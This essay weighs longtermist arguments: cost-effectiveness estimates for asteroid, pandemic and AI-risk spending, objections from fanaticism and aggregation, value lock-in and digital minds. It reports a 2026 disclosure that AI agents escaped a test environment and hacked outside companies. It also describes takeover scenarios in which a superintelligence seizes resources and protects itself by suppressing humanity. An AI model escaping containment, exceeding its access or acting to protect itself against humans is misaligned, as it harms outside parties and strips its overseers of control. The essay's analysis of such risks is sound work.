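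The value of spending more to prevent extinction depends heavily on what work remains, as the search for asteroids illustrates. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million by 2012 and had found over 90 per cent of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that every $100 spent on it lowered extinction risk by 5 in 10¹⁶. With 10¹⁴ future people, that is 0.05 lives saved, or one life for every $2,000. Finding the remaining asteroids more than ten kilometres across could cost another $1.2 billion, and the remaining danger is small. With the same number of future people, each $100 would then save 0.00003 lives, or one life for every $3.3 million.

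Greaves and MacAskill also consider would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force and would not have thought of promoting science. People today may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a society unsure how to help could fund research, or save money until a good opportunity appears. A critic then has to show that no such opportunity exists or is ever likely to appear, which is hard to do. However, research and savings help only if later generations use them well.

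In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, a chapter of the Oxford volume, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) are more cautious about what else would last. They think it is generally hard to influence the far future, but that extinction and similar catastrophes are exceptions because their effects would clearly persist. Most other proposals rely on more speculative chains of cause and effect. This limits the reply to Setiya, because the most reliable way to have a lasting effect is to prevent extinction, and the value of doing so depends heavily on a disputed view about new lives. Improving the lives of people who will exist anyway is less controversial, but it is harder to be sure that the improvement would last.

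### Tiny probabilities

Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand people for certain with a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but almost certainly lets the thousand die without saving anyone else. A theory is fanatical if it always recommends such gambles, however small the chance. Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most serious objections to strong longtermism.

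Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that fanaticism is difficult to avoid. They start with a guaranteed benefit and replace it step by step, each time lowering the probability slightly and raising the prize enormously. Anyone who denies that the final long shot is better than the guaranteed benefit must either refuse a step, passing up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or accept that a series of improvements can lead to something that isn't better. Chappell stresses that this is a problem for every theory of how to value uncertain prospects, not just for utilitarianism.

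The mammal-based figure is less exposed to the charge because it doesn't rely on an unlikely, enormous future. In the calculation that opened this section, the only tiny probability is the one in 100 million chance that the action prevents extinction. The low estimate can rest on a one in a billion credence in settling the Solar System. With that credence, the chance that the action prevents extinction and settlement also happens is one in 10¹⁷. Someone who ignores chances below one in a billion can therefore accept the calculation for Earth and reject the one for space, but someone who ignores chances below one in a million has to reject both.

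Greaves and MacAskill note that people wear seat belts and cycle helmets to avoid risks of about one in a million, and they argue that societies can reduce existential risk by much more than that. They suggest that a billion dollars of careful spending could lower it by one in 100,000. A donor who gives $10,000 would then reduce the risk by only one in ten billion, so they think fanaticism is a more serious worry for individuals than for governments.

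### Strong claims against many weak ones

An action can have the greatest expected value without being a duty. The philosopher Emma Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a bystander who can stop a train before it kills an unconscious man on the track, but only by making the passengers late. She thinks the bystander must stop it, however many passengers there are. On theories that forbid adding up such small complaints, the right choice depends on how much each person has at stake.

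Curran applies this to a donor who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. The research saves fifty people in expectation. But it raises each of the 100 million people's chance of survival by only one in two million, while the treatment would almost certainly save each patient. If the donor compares people one at a time, the patients have much stronger claims.

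Some philosophers would answer that the donor should think about the fifty people who will actually be saved, whoever they turn out to be. Curran replies that there are no such people, because either the catastrophe happens and kills 100 million, or it doesn't and kills nobody. The donor can be almost sure that the research will save no one, and there is no outcome in which it saves exactly fifty.

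Other theories allow people to add up weaker claims if those claims are strong enough to be relevant. Curran tests relevance by asking what someone may refuse to do for another person. If a child is choking across the road, the tiny risk of being hit by a car does not justify a passer-by in refusing to help. She concludes that a tiny risk of death is not relevant to someone else's near-certain death, so the 100 million claims still cannot be added together.

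Curran faces a serious objection in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, her chapter for the Oxford volume. A city of ten million people has a 0.05 per cent risk of destruction by a volcano, and a government can either protect it or treat one dying patient. Protecting the city saves 5,000 people in expectation, and forbidding this seems absurd. Curran replies that a large enough programme of disaster protection can be expected to save someone eventually, while attempts to control the far future cannot. About 4,600 independent projects like the volcano one would give a 90 per cent chance that at least one saves a city. If each project had only a one in 100 million chance of mattering, the same assurance would require about 230 million projects. This difference is real, but no government has 4,600 such cities to protect, and Curran accepts that her defence does not cover many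 projects that seem clearly justified.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose one of the best options when a great deal is at stake, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is fairly small. They think that decisions about charity and careers meet these conditions. In reply to those who refuse to add up small benefits, they point out that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other person, but may still have had a duty to fight. They concede that such examples don't involve leaving identified people to die, which is what happens to Curran's ten patients. They say that the stakes are high enough at least on their two larger estimates of the future population, but don't extend that claim to the mammal-based estimate.

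### What ordinary longtermism needs

Ordinary longtermism treats the far future as one key priority among others. It requires that people can predictably improve that future, but it is compatible with either reading of "future people count". Someone who is neutral about creating new lives can still support it by trying to make future lives better. Ordinary longtermism doesn't require counting every tiny probability in full, or letting many small benefits override a dying patient's claim, because a society can devote substantial resources to the future and still treat the patient.

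Strong longtermism is true only if the best options for the far future do many times more good than anything people can do for the present. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, that requires giving small probabilities full weight, and some of their own examples fall short if the future population is only 10¹⁴. Turning the view into a duty also requires an answer to Curran. Even then, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard case supports only a minimal version, on which philanthropists, some policymakers and people choosing careers should do much more about a few technological dangers. This might take less than 2 per cent of the world's income and leave most everyday decisions unchanged. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the case may be stronger for institutions than for individuals.

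## What the number adds to the case for work on AI risk

In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill estimated what money spent on AI risk could achieve. They were concerned with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every domain. Experts tended to put the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe at 1 to 10 per cent. Greaves and MacAskill used a much lower figure, 0.1 per cent over the coming century, and assumed that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending would prevent 1 per cent of those catastrophes. With 10¹⁴ future lives, their mammal-based estimate, the billion dollars is worth

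10¹⁴ lives × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁹ lives.

That is 100 lives for every $100. Their benchmark for helping people now is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives for every $100. The table gives results for all three of their estimates of the future population.

| Lives saved per $100 | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
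| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

With 10¹⁴ future lives, only the work on AI saves more lives per $100 than bednets. The pandemic figure is for the $250 billion programme that Thorstad examined, and assumes a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction from a pandemic this century. Published estimates of that chance range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, and at 1 in 50 the programme would save about 8 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill leave out the method behind the highest estimates because it has known flaws.

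The mammal-based number therefore doesn't favour AI work by itself. AI work comes out ahead because of two further estimates, of how likely a catastrophe is and how much of the danger money can remove. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such calculations. The estimate of likelihood, 0.1 per cent, has some support because it is well below what most experts said. Nothing similar supports the assumption that a billion dollars prevents one catastrophe in a hundred, but AI work would still match bednets if the money prevented only one in 400,000.

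The next table puts other inputs into the same formula. Only the first row is Greaves and MacAskill's own result.

| Lives at stake | Chance of AI catastrophe | Share that $1 billion prevents | Lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 0.1% | 1% | 100 |
| 100 trillion | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 30 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 0.03 |
| 8 billion (people alive now) | 0.1% | 1% | 0.008 |
| 8 billion (people alive now) | 5% | 1% | 0.4 |

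If fertility stays low and only 30 billion more people are ever born, as Geruso and Spears project, AI work does only slightly better than bednets. The estimate of 0.03 for AI work is an upper limit, because some of the 30 billion would be born before any catastrophe. Counting only people alive now, AI work does worse than bednets if the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent and sixteen times better if it is 5 per cent. Someone who accepts the higher risk, and the assumption about what a billion dollars can do, can therefore favour AI work over bednets without counting future people.

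The median answer was 5 per cent in surveys of AI researchers in both 2018 and 2022. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, the only major foundation with a key focus on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it, so a billion dollars would have paid for more than thirty years of its work. The US National Science Foundation has since added $20 million in grants for AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill call the neglect of AI risk crucial to their argument, because additional spending usually achieves less as the total grows, as it does with asteroids.

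### What people alive today have at stake

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should do far more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They consider disasters that kill at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the total risk at 17 per cent over a century. For an American, that is about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

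Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a set of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume these would lower the risk of catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 per cent a year. About four-fifths of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the cost.

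This is a good argument for government spending, but its test is far easier to pass than a comparison with bednets. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves about five million people worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each, which is twenty times the cost of saving a life with bednets. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of half a percentage point is more realistic, which lowers the cost to $16,000 per life. A government that already pays millions of dollars to prevent one road death should therefore fund the measures, but a donor who cares equally about everyone alive now, and about nobody else, should still buy bednets.

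The calculation also covers three dangers together, and AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate separately how much risk that money would remove. Using their own values, it would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe this decade by about one in 65,000 to be worth spending. That is a modest requirement if the risk from AI is close to Ord's 10 per cent a century.

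Shulman and Thornley have a further reason for leaving future people out of the case. If losing future generations would be overwhelmingly bad morally, governments should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They might have to cut pensions and medical care, or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from dangerous technologies. Voters would not accept this, so Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think would reduce existential risk almost as much. They leave a smaller role for longtermist spending on things that do little for people now, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

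Some of the 2026 calls to slow AI development also rest on present interests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, the same month, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. They open their statement, reproduced in the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by saying that AI could bring a dramatically better future but might not. That concern could cover people alive now, later generations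 or both.

Counting only present people can also support going faster. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy as long as

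(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be a third. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually a few years at most. He suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, though he says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

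The number of future people greatly affects how much delay to AI is justified. About 62 million people die each year. If delaying AI by a year leads to that many deaths, and only the eight billion people alive now count, the delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If 10¹⁴ future lives count too, a reduction of one in 1.6 million is enough. The interests of people alive now can justify spending on safety, but they justify much less delay than the interests of future people do.

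Olle Häggström, who has long worked on AI risk and credits Bostrom as a major influence, attacks the analysis in *Full speed ahead!*. He objects that it ignores how much people alive today care about later generations, and that few of them would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people. Bostrom acknowledges that he has left the interests of possible future people for later work, but Häggström doubts that it is safe to do the research in that order.

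### A catastrophe with survivors

Unlike an asteroid that wipes out humanity, an AI catastrophe could leave a great many future people. In one case that Greaves and MacAskill describe, a superintelligent system seeks resources and protection from threats to achieve its goals, and so kills or permanently suppresses human beings. In another, an authoritarian state builds superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police and soldiers prevent any rebellion, and the leader eventually hands power to an AI successor with the same goals. Because almost any ambitious goal, whether doing research or building enormous temples, takes resources and labour, either ruler might settle other star systems and keep a huge workforce made up largely of digital minds.

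The calculation for AI treats a catastrophe as the loss of every future life. Under a lasting dictatorship, those people would still live, but their lives would be worse. So even someone who is neutral about creating new lives has a reason to care about this outcome, as long as the regime is a persistent state.

*What We Owe the Future* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, could lock in one set of values indefinitely. MacAskill reasons that people can copy software exactly, so an AGI need never age or die. Rulers could give such systems their own goals, or perhaps upload their own minds. If one set of values came to dominate the world, most likely through conquest, no rival would remain to displace it. MacAskill would therefore like humanity to keep its options open, and ideally to spend centuries working out what a good society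 is before doing anything irreversible, a period he calls the long reflection. He acknowledges that, paradoxically, preventing a worse lock-in may require locking in some institutions first.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would make values permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan but often change their values, and that software changes and decays too. Permanent values would require a single power that takes over the world and whose values never change. Hanson thinks only one of the scenarios MacAskill offers could produce such a power, and he finds it unlikely. In that scenario, which comes from Bostrom, a single AI improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else combined. Hanson also warns that a central authority strong enough to limit competition and organise a long reflection could itself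 cause a lock-in.

Hanson's warning about central authority is hard to answer, because the long reflection needs somebody to enforce it. His examples are weaker evidence that AI-backed regimes would drift, since no firm or nation has been able to copy its leaders or staff its army with machines that share their goals. He adds that any power on Earth would meet alien competitors in about a billion years, but a regime that lasted a million years would span the whole future in the mammal-based estimate. To last that long on average, though, it could face no more than a one in a million chance of collapse each year, and nobody has evidence that any institution can be that stable.

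### Whether digital minds count as future people

Including digital minds makes Newberry's estimate for a future on Earth ten thousand times larger. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that counting them could lead people to favour replacing humanity. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he criticises total utilitarianism, which says to maximise the sum of well-being regardless of who has it. If AIs can get more happiness than humans from the same energy, this view implies that resources should go to AIs. Hendrycks cites a paper in which Shulman and Bostrom discuss giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital beings and 0.01 per cent to humans.

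Newberry's figures show how strong the pressure could be. Suppose a society can either keep humans in control, with 10¹⁴ lives to come, or take a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of 10¹⁸ equally good digital lives and a 99 per cent chance of no future at all. The gamble is worth 10¹⁶ lives in expectation, a hundred times as much as keeping humans in control, even though humanity doesn't survive whether the gamble succeeds or fails.

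A utilitarian can reply that an unaligned AI would pursue some arbitrary goal rather than anyone's happiness, so letting it take over is no way to create a happy digital population. Anyone who could direct an AI well enough to create one could also keep humans alive with little loss of total well-being. Hendrycks answers that nobody controls outcomes so precisely, and that people who count only total well-being will choose AIs over humans if they ever have to choose. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction. His evidence that the view is common in AI companies is also thin. It consists mostly of personal connections and one researcher's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept extinction because AI would be morally superior.

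Hendrycks prefers a theory he calls Eigenism, which says people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a critique that appeared before his essay, asks whether morality could make a person matter 360 billion times more than a foreign stranger. Rejecting Eigenism doesn't solve total utilitarianism's problems, however. Longtermists can resist the gamble by not basing every decision on the largest possible population, but the largest estimates then lend less support to strong longtermism.

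### From survival to the quality of the future

MacAskill's more recent work puts less weight on whether humanity survives and more on what happens if it does. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, puts the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century above 80 per cent, but expects a surviving future to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. Taking 80 and 10 per cent exactly, removing all the risk of catastrophe gains

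0.2 × 10% = 2% of the value of the best feasible future,

while making every surviving future as good as possible gains

0.8 × 90% = 72%.

Raising the value of a surviving future from 10 per cent of the best possible to 100 per cent would do 36 times as much good as removing the risk entirely. Raising it to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing the risk. If a surviving future would be 80 per cent as good as the best, making it the best and removing the risk would do equal good.

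The number of future people doesn't affect this comparison, because doubling it doubles both gains, but it still matters when comparing either kind of work with bednets. MacAskill's low figure for a surviving future depends on his view that a society could be wonderful by present standards and still fall far short of what is possible. Reasonable people could put that figure several times higher or lower, which would change the ratio.

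The size of a problem is also a poor guide to how much anyone can do about it. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his new emphasis, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are about equally important. He adds that special obligations to people alive now generally favour preventing catastrophes. For AI, his approach means giving more attention to who controls advanced systems, what values those systems have, and what rights digital beings should get.

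In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and a co-author argue against Bostrom's proposal that people trying to do good impartially should aim above all to prevent existential catastrophe. In their main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. If a future with neither extinction nor the world government is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95, but someone following Bostrom's proposal would accept it.

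The rule would be safe if almost every possible future were either excellent or nearly worthless, since little besides preventing catastrophe would then matter much. Bostrom has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might move towards the best possible one over time. MacAskill and his co-author reply that an immortal dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. They propose measures that postpone permanent decisions, such as treaties that expire unless governments renew them and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space.

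Their example depends on the harm being permanent. In a million-year future of constant size, the world government does more harm than good only if its bad effects last longer than about 200,000 years. If people regained their freedom after a thousand years, accepting the government would have been far better than refusing it.
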